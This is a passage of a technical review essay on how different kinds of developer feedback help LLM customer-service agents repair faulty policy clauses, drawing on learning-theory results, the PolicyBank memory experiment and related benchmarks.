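| Whether all the steps are right | *S*^*L* | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The first row comes from counting the possible sequences. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000, and a failure rules out only the one the learner tried. An attempt with four right steps gets the same "fail" as an attempt with none.

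Telling the learner where its first error is turns this product into a sum. If the first error is at step 3, the learner can keep steps 1 and 2, which must be right, and try another option for step 3. Each step has nine wrong options, so the learner fails at most 5 × 9 = 45 times. The paper's proof gives a slightly looser limit of *S* × *L* + 1, or 51.

With corrections, the learner doesn't have to search for the right action at each step. The correction after each failure gives it the right action for at least one more step, so after five failures it knows the whole sequence, whether each step has ten options or ten thousand. A full demonstration gives it the whole sequence in one message.

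Most of the gain in this example comes from knowing where the error is, which cuts 100,000 to 50. The correction then reduces the number by another factor of ten. It helps less when each step has fewer options. With only two, it adds nothing, because a learner told which step is wrong can switch to the other option.

In another example from the paper, the learner has to find a hidden string of *L* digits, each zero or one. If it is told which digits of its guess are right, it can work out the string after one attempt, whereas it could need 2^*L* attempts, or 1,024 for ten digits, if it is told only whether the whole string is right.

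### From steps to policy decisions

The five steps in the delay task might be finding the right reservation, deciding whether the customer is eligible, deciding whether the complaint qualifies, choosing the kind of compensation and setting the amount. The feedback "You failed" belongs in the first row of the table, and "the mistake was in how you handled the complaint" belongs in the second.

Required-action feedback can fit more than one row. If the agent got only one decision wrong, "you should have sent $50" may work like a correction. If the developer lists every action the agent should have taken, the list is a demonstration of the actions but not of the decisions behind them. The agent can infer that the complaint qualified for compensation, but not which condition it had misunderstood.

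The mathematical example also has the same solution on every attempt, while an agent's next customer may need something else. Xu and colleagues say their analysis still applies when the situation changes. Each hypothesis must then cover what to do in every situation, so many hypotheses may still be possible after a demonstration for one customer. The value of 1 in the last row applies to an agent that repeats one task, and an agent learning the whole policy will usually need more.

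Clauses also interact, unlike the steps, which each have one right option whatever the learner chooses elsewhere. For example, the right amount of compensation depends on how many passengers the agent found in the reservation, so correcting an early decision can change what is right later. Some tasks can be done in more than one order, so "the first error" may have no clear meaning in them.

The largest difference is probably what the learner knows at the start. The figure of 100,000 applies to a learner that has no idea which options are likely. A language model that has read the policy will usually get most of the decisions right and have a few plausible alternatives for the rest. If it is unsure about only two decisions and sees three options for each, the four rows become 9, 6, 2 and 1. The gap still matters, since nine attempts may mean nine unhappy customers, but it is no longer exponential.

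Strong prior guesses can also mislead an agent. In the delay case, the written policy suggests the wrong reading, so a careful agent may leave the right one off its list of possible readings.

### Learning requirements instead of steps

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) uses a model that resembles a written policy more closely. A user has *K* hidden requirements, such as that a film be from the 1990s or that a trip stay within a budget. The learner has a list of *H* candidate requirements that includes them. Each requirement applies to every proposal the learner might make, much as a policy clause applies to many customers.

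The learner adds one candidate at a time to its working set and makes proposals that satisfy the whole set. If the feedback shows only whether something in the set is wrong, the number of candidates the learner may have to test is roughly proportional to *H*. If a comment also names a missing requirement with probability *p*, the number is roughly proportional to *K*/*p* and doesn't depend on the length of the list.

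Li and colleagues tested this on Mastermind, the game of guessing a hidden colour code. With three positions and 20 colours, there were 60 candidates of the form "this position has this colour". When feedback could only contradict its guesses, the learner tested an average of 50.8 candidates and solved 74% of the games. When feedback could also name a requirement, it tested an average of 18.1 and solved 99%. With only nine candidates, naming requirements reduced the average from 9.1 to 3.9. Even with named requirements, the learner needed more tests when there were more candidates.

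The learner treats each named requirement as a suggestion and tests it repeatedly before adopting it permanently. This helps when the learner misunderstands a comment. In a film-recommendation task, the researchers replaced half of the named requirements with wrong ones. The cautious learner succeeded in 60% of runs, while the best version that adopted each requirement immediately succeeded in 8%.

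But the *K*/*p* guarantee holds only if every wrong candidate conflicts with what the user wants. Policy clauses often break this condition, as the delay clause does when a customer wants to cancel.

An agent can also know the requirements and still fail to meet them. On 50 travel-planning requests, an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model, identified every requirement in 84% of cases, but only 16% of its final plans passed all the checks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%. Most of the small model's failed plans therefore failed in execution, and explaining the requirements further would not have fixed them.

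### HELiX and its assumptions

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that learns from comments. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far, within a margin for noise, and takes an action that is best under all of them if one exists. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis. The resulting comment either confirms the prediction or helps to eliminate the hypothesis.

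This avoids pointless questions. The four readings left at the end of the 32-candidate example all call for the same certificate, so HELiX would send it to that customer without asking.

The paper proves that the algorithm's total loss over *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to *T*^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring a factor that depends on the number of hypotheses. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof requires three conditions, each of which can fail for a policy agent.

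- **The truth is among the hypotheses, and the agent can tell which actions each hypothesis favours.** If the agent never considers that the wish to cancel might be irrelevant, it has no correct hypothesis to keep.
- **The agent can interpret the comments.** It has to recognise that "compensation should have been offered" contradicts one reading and not another.
- **The feedback is unbiased.** Individual comments may be wrong, but on average the true hypothesis must fit them at least as well as any other. The answer key in the tax task fails this condition, because it skipped the same step every time.

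Small violations weaken the guarantee only to a limited extent. If the verifier's average penalty on the true hypothesis is up to Δ too high, the guarantee worsens by a term of order √Δ that accumulates over the rounds, so a small but persistent error never averages out.

In practice, a language model has to perform most of the algorithm's steps. It proposes several hypotheses with an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. The researchers tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with 20 moves per game. HELiX scored more points than an agent that formed one hypothesis and immediately acted on it, especially in Minesweeper. Both agents received the same feedback, so the games test the search method, not the table's comparison between kinds of feedback. The model is also more than two years old, and a current one may need less help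 exploring.

Xu and colleagues note that a high dimension doesn't prove that learning must be slow. Some problems have an infinite dimension and are still easy. Suppose that the actions' rewards could be almost anything, but the feedback always names the best action. The dimension is infinite because a learner could go on being surprised by the other actions' rewards indefinitely, but it has no reason to try them, and HELiX solves the problem in one step. This caveat doesn't affect the first row of the table, because a learner with no prior knowledge and only pass/fail verdicts would need about 50,000 attempts on average to find one sequence among 100,000.

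### Naming the feature that matters

A developer can also explain how a case differs from an earlier one. Dasgupta and colleagues introduced a protocol for this in 2018, called discriminative feature feedback. The learner gives an answer and cites an earlier case as its reason. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that only one of the two cases has. For example, if the learner calls a horse a zebra and cites an earlier picture of a zebra, the teacher replies that the animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

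An airline agent might refuse to give a customer a certificate, citing an earlier customer who complained about a delay and rightly received nothing. The developer could reply that the current customer should get $50 because, unlike the earlier one, he has travel insurance. This reply gives the agent the correct action and one of the conditions for it.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) constructs a problem in which a learner that is told the correct answer after every case can still make an unlimited number of mistakes. If the learner is also given the distinguishing feature as a reason for the answer, the best learner makes at most one mistake. The problem is artificial, but it proves that the right answer alone can be far less useful than the right answer with a reason.

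Another of their results applies to rules that look like policy clauses. Suppose there are *R* rules, each of which requires at most *M* features to be present, and every other case gets a default answer such as a refusal. The best learner makes at most *R* × *M* mistakes. With six rules of three features each, the limit is 18 mistakes, however many irrelevant facts the customer records contain.

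These limits assume a teacher who is always right. With ordinary correct answers, a problem that is learnable from a perfect teacher remains learnable when the teacher sometimes errs, meaning that the learner's extra mistakes per case shrink towards zero. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that with feature feedback, some problems are easy with a perfect teacher, but no algorithm can guarantee that the extra mistakes per case shrink towards zero once the teacher errs.

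## An experiment that varied only the feedback

The results so far come mostly from mathematics and games, but Choi and colleagues tested the same idea on a customer-service agent. They gave the agent a memory for the company's rules, had a second model revise that memory after every task, and varied the feedback. In one version the developer gave only a pass/fail verdict, and in another the developer also stated what the agent should have done. A third version used corrected rules that the researchers had written. On airline tasks built around faulty clauses, the agent passed 31% of attempts with verdicts alone and 74% when the developer also stated the correct action.

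### A memory with one entry per rule

An agent usually gets the whole policy in its instructions. PolicyBank, the system the paper is named after, splits the policy into entries, each covering one thing a tool can do. The tool for cancelling reservations, for example, could have one entry for customers with insurance and another for those who aren't eligible. Choi and colleagues chose this unit because policies restrict particular actions, and a single conversation may involve several of them.

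Each entry has five parts. The *trigger* is the situation in which the entry applies, the *preconditions* are what the agent must check first, *eligibility* sets out who qualifies, and the *action* is what to do. The *key insight* records what experience has added to the written policy. An entry on delay compensation might change like this after a correction:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
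| Trigger | The customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel. | The customer complains about a delay. |
| Preconditions | Find the reservation, confirm the delay, count the passengers. | Same |
| Eligibility | Silver or gold member, travel insurance, or business class. | Same |
| Action | Offer a certificate of $50 per passenger. | Same |
| Key insight | None | Customers who keep their booking qualify too. |

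Before the first task, the reviewing model writes a set of entries from the policy, the list of tools and a description of the database. These entries can therefore repeat the policy's faults. The agent that talks to customers has a tool for looking up entries and is instructed to use it whenever a customer raises something new. It sees a list of titles, chooses the relevant ones and receives their full text. In the researchers' tests, this worked almost as well as giving the agent every entry at once.

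When a conversation ends, the reviewing model reads the trace and the developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. Its main difficulty is telling a misreading from an execution failure, such as miscounting the passengers. An entry should stay as it is after an execution failure, but it may need to change if the agent followed it correctly and still failed.

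### Parents and sisters

A correction is only useful if it carries over to other customers. To test whether it does, Choi and colleagues wrote three "sister" tasks for each of the ten original tasks that a faulty clause affects, which they call parents. One sister simplifies the parent, another changes the customer, and the third adds complications.

The parent task in the delay family is the one in which the customer complains while booking a flight to New York. The first sister task is the simpler delay case from the start of the report. In the second, a silver member with a booking for three complains, and the right certificate is worth $150. In the third, the customer can't remember the reservation number and gives the wrong number of passengers.

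The agent worked through the original tasks in five different random orders, with each parent task followed immediately by its sisters. The reviewing model updated the memory after every task, including the sisters. This schedule is easy for any memory, since a real agent might go weeks between two customers with the same problem. It also makes pass/fail feedback more useful than it would be in deployment. An agent that fails on one customer immediately meets three more whose cases depend on the same clause, so it can try something else, much as if it could retry the first case.

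The airline part has 21 sister tasks but only three faulty clauses. Nine tasks concern delay compensation, nine concern travel insurance, and three concern changes between airports that serve the same city. Each of the two larger groups also has three parent tasks, so by the time the agent reaches the last sister task, it has already handled 11 tasks with the same fault.

### Verdicts against required actions

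The researchers compared kinds of feedback only on the airline tasks and only with Gemini 3 Pro, which served as both agent and reviewing model. The table gives pass^*k* on the sister tasks for *k* from 1 to 4.

| *k* | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and required action | Policy clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
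| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

If the score with the clarification is the best an agent could achieve, the gap to close at pass^1 is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. Pass/fail verdicts closed (0.31 − 0.01)/0.89, or about 34%, of that gap, and required actions closed (0.74 − 0.01)/0.89, or 82%. The paper's abstract reports the 82% figure, which is the most favourable one. At pass^4, required actions closed 0.48/0.87, or 55%, of the gap, and verdicts closed none of it.

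As *k* rises, the verdict-only agent's scores fall about as they would if it had an independent 31% chance of passing each task on every trial. Its pass^2 would then be 0.31² = 0.10, its pass^3 0.03 and its pass^4 0.01, and the measured values are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.00. So the agent passed each task about a third of the time, as though by luck, rather than learning some tasks and missing others. The reviewing model probably guessed which clause was faulty, and guessed differently from one trial to the next.

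With required actions, by contrast, the agent passed about ten of the 21 tasks in all four attempts, for a pass^4 of 0.48. If every task had the same 74% chance of passing on each attempt, pass^4 would be only 0.30. The agent had learned some of the rules well enough to apply them every time. This consistency matters more to a company than the pass rate, since customers with the same problem expect the same answer.

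Even with the clarification, the agent scored below 100%. It did worse on the complicated sister tasks, as did the agent with required actions, and Choi and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the tasks. An agent that knows about the certificate can still believe a customer who gives the wrong number of passengers.

The difference between 31% and 74% is large, but it rests on very few clauses. The 43 points equal nine of the 21 tasks, which is the size of the delay group or the insurance group, so an agent that mastered one more clause than another would show the same difference. The paper has no breakdown by clause, so readers can't tell whether the improvement was spread evenly across clauses. Running the tasks in five orders reduces the effect of luck but adds no clauses, and the tables give averages without showing how much the five orders differed.

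### Effects on the other tasks

A wrong repair can also damage rules that were fine. The agent's scores on the 50 original airline tasks measure this damage.

| Condition | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Verdict only | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Verdict and required action | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Policy clarification | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Pass/fail verdicts slightly lowered the scores. The one-point drop at pass^1 is half a task and means little, but the six-point drop at pass^4 means that the agent no longer reliably passed three tasks. This harm would be expected if a reviewer responded to a "fail" verdict after an execution failure by rewriting a correct rule, but three tasks are too few to be sure.

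The score in the bottom row is 0.68 at every value of *k*, which means that each task either passed every time or failed every time. This is odd because results varied between attempts in all the other conditions. The score is also surprisingly low. Seven of the 50 original tasks are parents, and the corrected rules should have fixed most of them, for a gain of up to 14 points, but the actual gain was two points. The parents may have been hard for other reasons as well, or the corrected rules may have caused errors elsewhere, but Choi and colleagues don't discuss the small gain. This is a reason to treat "82% of the gap" with some caution, since the size of the gap depends on the clarification's score. The difference between verdicts and required actions doesn't depend on that score.

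### Is repairing a policy deduction?

Choi and colleagues explain their result by arguing that an agent can acquire a skill through practice, but that repairing a policy is a "deductive" process, and a binary signal can't show which clause is wrong. A series of verdicts on well-chosen cases can identify a faulty clause, as the group-testing example showed, but their agent couldn't choose which customers came next.

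A pass/fail verdict helps much more with an execution failure than with a policy gap. If the agent charges for a bag that the policy makes free, its trace conflicts with the policy, and a reviewer told only "fail" can find the mistake by rereading the text. In the delay case, the trace agrees with the policy, so rereading doesn't help because the mistake is in the policy itself.

But deduction covers only part of the repair. If the agent should have sent this customer $50 and the written clause forbids it, the clause must be wrong for this customer. That doesn't establish what the clause should have been, because several rules would lead to the same certificate, as in the 32-candidate example. Choosing among them requires guessing the airline's reasons, and the guess can be wrong, as it was when the reviewing model made the insurance rule too generous after one correction. This probably explains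 some of the remaining gap between the required action and the clarification.

Clarifying the policy works best, so a developer might reasonably ask why anything else is needed. Choi and colleagues answer that rewriting a clause is easy once someone has found it, and that finding it gets harder as policies and tools multiply. Their own case partly supports this, since finding four faulty clauses took runs of four models and a manual inspection. But in the experiment, someone still had to know the right action for every failed task.

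### Other kinds of memory

The researchers ran PolicyBank and three earlier agent memory systems on the same tasks. Synapse, from 2024, saves the traces of successful tasks and shows the agent similar ones as examples. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), also from 2024, condenses successful traces into general routines. Neither was designed to learn from failures.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, described a memory system that stores lessons from an agent's successes and failures. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without an answer key. It then writes several short lessons about strategies to repeat or mistakes to avoid, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

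The three systems normally search their memory once, at the start of a task. Customers often change the subject, so Choi and colleagues had the systems search again after every customer message. This gave them an advantage over the PolicyBank agent, which had to decide for itself when to look something up. The table shows pass^1 on the sister tasks for both models tested as agents.

| Memory | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, retail | Claude Opus 4.5, retail |
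|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Synapse | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| AWM | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| PolicyBank | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

When the feedback includes verdicts and required actions, PolicyBank scores highest in every column. It leads ReasoningBank by 19 to 51 points. The two score about the same on the original tasks, so PolicyBank's advantage is specific to faulty clauses.

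Synapse and AWM do poorly because when an agent follows a faulty clause and fails, the failure never enters the memory. The memory holds only cases in which following the text worked, such as delayed customers who wanted to cancel and got their certificate. These examples support the faulty condition. Choi and colleagues write that the two systems often do worse than no memory, but the table shows this only for Claude on the retail tasks. In the other columns, the systems make little difference or help a bit.

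Adding failed traces isn't enough on its own. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on simulated shopping websites with an older Gemini model. With failed traces added, Synapse's success rate rose from 40.6% to 41.7%, AWM's fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, and ReasoningBank's rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. A failed trace is a poor example to imitate, so the system has to extract a lesson from it first.

PolicyBank reports in its abstract that existing memories have "near-zero success" on these tasks. That is true of Synapse and AWM in the first column, where the agent without memory also scored 0.01. In the other columns, agents without memory passed between 30% and 47% of the time. Claude evidently departed from the policy's literal wording fairly often without any feedback. The comparison of verdicts and required actions also comes from the first column, the only setting where the agent scored near zero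 without memory. Nobody knows how large the difference would be for Claude, which had less to learn.

### Better memory or better feedback?

Choi and colleagues attribute PolicyBank's lead to its design. They argue that ReasoningBank's lessons are about whole tasks and are too general to identify a clause, whereas PolicyBank's entries are about single actions. But their paper does not state what feedback ReasoningBank received. If it received only pass/fail verdicts, or relied on its own judge as it did originally, the two systems differed in feedback as well as design.

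The verdict-only results suggest that feedback mattered more than PolicyBank's design. With Gemini on the airline tasks, PolicyBank scored 0.31 at pass^1 when it had only verdicts, compared with 0.23 for ReasoningBank. But at pass^4, PolicyBank scored 0.00 and ReasoningBank scored 0.10. PolicyBank's design therefore gave no clear advantage when the feedback didn't state the required action. It may still be a good place to store that action once the developer has stated it.

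Policy gaps are a particular problem for a system that judges its own work. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was 72.7% accurate on the shopping tasks. They then simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the correct labels at random, and ReasoningBank did about equally well at any accuracy between 70% and 90%. Random errors partly cancel out, but a judge that relies on a faulty clause makes the same error every time. It would approve each refusal to send a certificate, and the memory would store the refusal as a strategy that works.

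### Hints in the reviewer's instructions

The instructions for PolicyBank's reviewing model, which Choi and colleagues print in an appendix, contain worked examples of good entries. In one, about customers with some kind of coverage or protection, the advice is to "lean toward allowing the action if they provide any reasonable justification", which is very nearly the correction to the insurance clause. In another, about compensating customers for poor service, a phrase such as "if user wants to X" indicates when the agent should check eligibility and is not a condition for it, which is the correction to the delay clause. The instructions also list common types of gap and illustrate one with insurance that covers only specific reasons for cancelling.

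These two clauses determine the outcome of 18 of the 21 airline sister tasks. The reviewing model therefore had strong hints about most of the faults before it saw any feedback, and it already had the worked examples when it wrote the first set of entries.

The verdict-only score is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't test the memory and the hints without feedback. They compared an agent with no memory to one with a memory, a hinted reviewer and verdicts. The hints alone could have produced much of the rise from 0.01 to 0.31, in which case verdicts contributed less than 34% of the gap.

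The comparison between verdicts and required actions is more reliable, because the reviewing model had the same instructions in both conditions. Hints in those instructions can't alone explain why required actions did so much better, but they might have widened the difference. If the model already has a hint that the wish to cancel is irrelevant, the feedback "you should have sent $50" is enough for it to infer the right rule. Without the hint, it might infer a wrong one. The hints could just as easily have narrowed the difference, if verdicts would have done even worse without them. Finding out would require a test on clauses that weren't used to write the instructions.

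The retail tasks come closer to such a test, since no worked example resembles the rule on exchanging broken items. PolicyBank raised Claude's score on these tasks from 0.47 to 0.78 and Gemini's from 0.31 to 0.83. This suggests that the system can repair a clause without a similar example, but the evidence covers only one clause and nine tasks, and the researchers didn't vary the feedback on them.

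### What the developer actually told the agent

The paper describes the richer feedback as a statement of which actions the agent should have taken. It gives two samples but not the messages for individual tasks, and one of the samples is almost a policy clarification. If many of the messages were like that one, 0.74 is higher than what a developer can achieve by stating the action alone.

The appendix doesn't show how the developer's feedback reached the reviewing model. The printed template for the review after each task has places for the policy, the current entries and the trace, but none for the feedback, and under its instructions the model has to judge for itself whether the agent succeeded. The feedback must have been supplied in some other way, perhaps attached to the trace.

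The experiment also has no condition in which the developer points to the clause without stating the action, as in "the mistake was in how you applied the delay rule". In the five-step example that Xu and colleagues analysed, knowing where the error was accounted for most of the gain, and the correction added less. Required-action feedback on a policy task partly locates the error and partly corrects it, because a developer who mentions a certificate also draws attention to the compensation clause. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise from 0.31 to 0.74 came from pointing to the clause.

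### An answer key that others rejected

The dispute over the benchmark's answer key also affects how to read these scores, in a different way for each of the three airline clauses. The audit by Cuadron and colleagues includes a ruling on the certificate that contradicts the action required in the nine delay tasks. In the airport task, the auditors still moved the customer to JFK, but had the agent cancel the booking and make a new one instead of modifying it. They did not dispute the wider reading of the insurance clause.

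It doesn't matter much who is right when comparing kinds of feedback, because the developer's feedback and the marking followed the same key, so an agent that learned from the feedback earned higher marks. The dispute matters more for the absolute scores. A real company usually has a reason for what it wants, and a capable model given only a verdict may guess that reason and use it to work out the rule. If a requirement began as a labelling mistake, there may be no reason to find, and verdicts will look less useful than they would be in practice. Choi and colleagues limited this problem by drafting corrections that fit the policy's general intent, such as compensating a delayed passenger who still wants to fly, which an airline could reasonably do.

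No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and there are no published results for models newer than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both about a year old. A stronger reviewing model might identify the faulty clause from a bare "fail" more often, because it would know better what an airline is likely to want, and stating the action would then give less of an advantage. The stronger model might also draw better rules from a stated action, which would raise the score for that kind of feedback too.

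## Which part of a richer message does the work

When a developer tells an agent "you should have sent this customer $50," the message is longer than a pass/fail verdict, identifies the wrong decision and gives the right action. Choi and colleagues changed all three features at once, so we can't tell from their results which of them helped. Experiments on text games, programming, exam questions and hotel prices come closer to separating the effects of these features.

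### A list of permitted moves

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four error messages in 50 small text-adventure games. Each game has three rooms, four objects and a goal that takes two steps. A model writes a plan of up to four commands, and a program runs it from the start of the game. If the plan fails, the model reads an error message and writes a new plan, up to four plans in all.

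In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw error was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (the program counts from zero, so command 1 is the second). Another version of the message gave the failed command's position and repeated the command. The two fullest versions also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, one in prose and the other as labelled data fields. The table shows how many games two small models won.

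| Message after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28% | 16% |
| Position and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Position, rejected command and permitted commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information as labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The effect is even clearer without the games that the models won with their first plan, before they had any feedback. Of the remaining games, Qwen won 6 of 42 and Llama 2 of 44 after a raw error. When the message gave the permitted commands in prose, Qwen won 26 of 41 and Llama 23 of 44. Using labelled fields instead of prose saved a few calls but led to almost no extra wins.

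The second message repeats information the model already had. The raw error gives the number of the failed command, and every retry prompt includes the rejected plan, so the model can look the command up. The results therefore don't show that the error's location is unhelpful. The experiment also can't show how much worse a bare verdict such as "your plan failed" would have been, because none of the four messages is a bare verdict.

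The list of permitted commands only rules out moves the game would reject. The model still has to choose which remaining command leads to the goal. When the list was written in prose, Qwen lost 15 games, and only two of those ended on a forbidden command.

An airline could build a similar checker from its written policy and have it list the permitted actions whenever the agent tries a forbidden one. That would help with execution failures. But in the delay case, the right action is to issue the $50 certificate, which the written clause forbids, so the checker would leave it off the list.

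### A critic that doesn't know the rubric

If a longer message helps mainly by making the model think again, any thoughtful criticism should work as well. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks that require a model to apply specialist instructions. In one task, the model reviews material for a podcast under 18 requirements, such as flagging discriminatory interview questions and giving each issue one of three status labels. A grader checks the answer against a rubric and passes it only if it meets every requirement.

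Five models had up to five attempts at each of 30 tasks. The researchers took the requirements that each first attempt failed and counted how many the model met in its best later attempt.

| What the model sees before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
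| Its earlier answers and a critique from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

The first row shows how much a model fixes by luck when it just tries again. Verdicts did no better, and neither did critiques from a model that hadn't seen the rubric.

The blind critique serves as a control. It gives the model a second opinion, plenty of text and a reason to reconsider, but no information about what the grader accepts. It did almost no better than fresh attempts, so neither the length of the message nor the extra thought can explain the 73.8%.

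The result is also a warning to companies that have a second model review an agent's work. If the reviewer has only the same written policy, it has no more information than the blind critic had.

The informed critic gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 direct instructions, while the blind critic asked them probing questions. Both critics asked the other three models questions, yet those models repaired 70% to 75% of the failed requirements with informed questions and 31% to 44% with blind ones. So the informed critic didn't have to dictate the correction, but its questions could still reveal a lot. In the podcast task, it asked whether the labels followed the "expected three-level scheme", which is most of the requirement.

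A model that judges answers can also miss the improvements that come from user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revised with and without a user's comments. The answers revised without comments fixed the user's complaint less often, but in most settings a model acting as judge preferred them. A company that relied on such a judge might wrongly conclude that feedback wasn't worth collecting.

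### When an agent can find its own mistake

Pass/fail verdicts work much better in programming, at least for a strong model. Yen and colleagues gave four models 85 tasks from two benchmarks. Each task asks for a simple function and a harder one that builds on it. The models had five attempts. In the first condition, the attempts were independent. In the second, the model saw its earlier code and a message that it had failed the hidden tests. In the third, it also saw up to two of the failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs.

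| Model | MBPP Pro: independent | Verdict | Failed tests | HumanEval Pro: independent | Verdict | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

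The verdict raised Sonnet's score by 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other, nearly half of what the failed tests added. Gemini gained 8 to 10 points, and the other two models gained at most 3.3. This is evidence that a bare "fail" can help.

Sonnet could use the verdict because the problem statement correctly described what the program should do. Once it knew that its code was wrong, it could compare the code with the statement and find the conflict. An agent can diagnose its own error when it has a correct description of the right result and enough skill to check its work against that description. DeepSeek and Qwen had the same description, so they probably lacked the skill.

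In a policy gap such as the delay case, the description itself is wrong. Extra skill can help the agent guess what the airline wants, but it can't help the agent detect the error by checking.

Fifteen of the original 100 programming tasks accidentally had the same fault, because their tests called a function that the prompt never named. One of these tasks asked for a program that checks whether any of several bank accounts goes below zero. Sonnet called its function `below_zero_main` and failed. The failed test showed a call to `any_account_below_zero`, so Sonnet changed the name, kept the logic and passed. Sonnet could not have found the right name by checking its logic, which was already correct.

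Yen and colleagues left these 15 tasks out of the coding scores, so the table shows how well verdicts help with bugs but provides little evidence about hidden requirements. A business rule is usually easier to guess than a function name because the company has a reason for it. A strong agent may therefore do better on policy gaps than the bank-account example suggests.

Even a detailed message can help only if the checker notices the failure. Ray and Goyal also ran 15 programming tasks in which the checker could use only one visible test. Qwen's first answer passed that test on all 15 tasks, so Qwen never got feedback, even though one of the answers failed the full set of hidden tests.

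### Pointing to the requirement

Researchers have found that models are better at correcting errors than at finding them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that the models of the time generally struggled to find a logical mistake in a solution. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, performance improved on all five kinds of reasoning task tested. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating the mistake in a student's work, even when given a reference solution.

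*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. The model writes an answer and then has four chances to revise it. The table shows how many answers passed in the end.

| What the model gets before revising | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
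|---|---|---|
| An invitation to improve the answer | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The checklist items it failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Without help, the models barely improved on their first answers, of which 4.7% and 29.5% had passed. This condition gives a model less information than a pass/fail verdict would, because the model isn't told that its answer failed and decides for itself whether to keep revising. Showing the models the full checklist, which lists what the grader will look for but not which items the answer failed, raised both pass rates by about 44 percentage points. Pointing out the failed items added another 19 to 22 points.

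Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. For some of the problems, the test doesn't fully separate these two abilities, because the checklist reveals part of the answer. One problem is to find the chance that a randomly jumping marble reaches one bin before another. Its checklist includes whether the answer recognises that the probability is linear or constant across certain stretches of bins, which is the main insight in the solution. An item about a chess game gives no such help, because it covers only whether the answer correctly identifies the player with the white pieces.

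In another test, the researchers showed the models only half of each checklist. The models fixed the items they had seen but still did poorly on the rest. A customer-service agent might likewise correct how it handles delays after a comment about delays but keep misreading the insurance clause.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may find more of their own errors. That should help most when the question or the policy contains the standard for judging the answer, as in the coding tasks.

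### Hotel prices without the right price for each case

A developer may know roughly where an agent goes wrong without knowing the right action in each case. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, studied this in a hotel-pricing simulator. The rule to repair is a table of 9,000 target prices that depend on the time left before the stay, the number of rooms available and the state of the market. The simulator also has a fixed pricing rule that the hotel uses as its benchmark.

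The model that edits the table gets a report on 12 broad regions, such as early booking with many free rooms and a strong market. For each region, the report compares how often the current table and the benchmark use each price. The model isn't given the benchmark's code, the benchmark's price in any particular situation or the revenue. Based on the report, it raises or lowers a block of prices. It proposed 20 edits in each of 125 separate runs, which produced 2,500 candidate tables. Another program picked the table whose mix of prices was closest to the benchmark's.

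| Method | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|
| Starting table, the same price everywhere | $102.75 |
| Benchmark | $108.75 |
| Language model with correct reports | $108.47 |
| Reports converted directly into prices, without a language model | $107.90 |
| Random edits, about 2,500 candidates | $93.90 |
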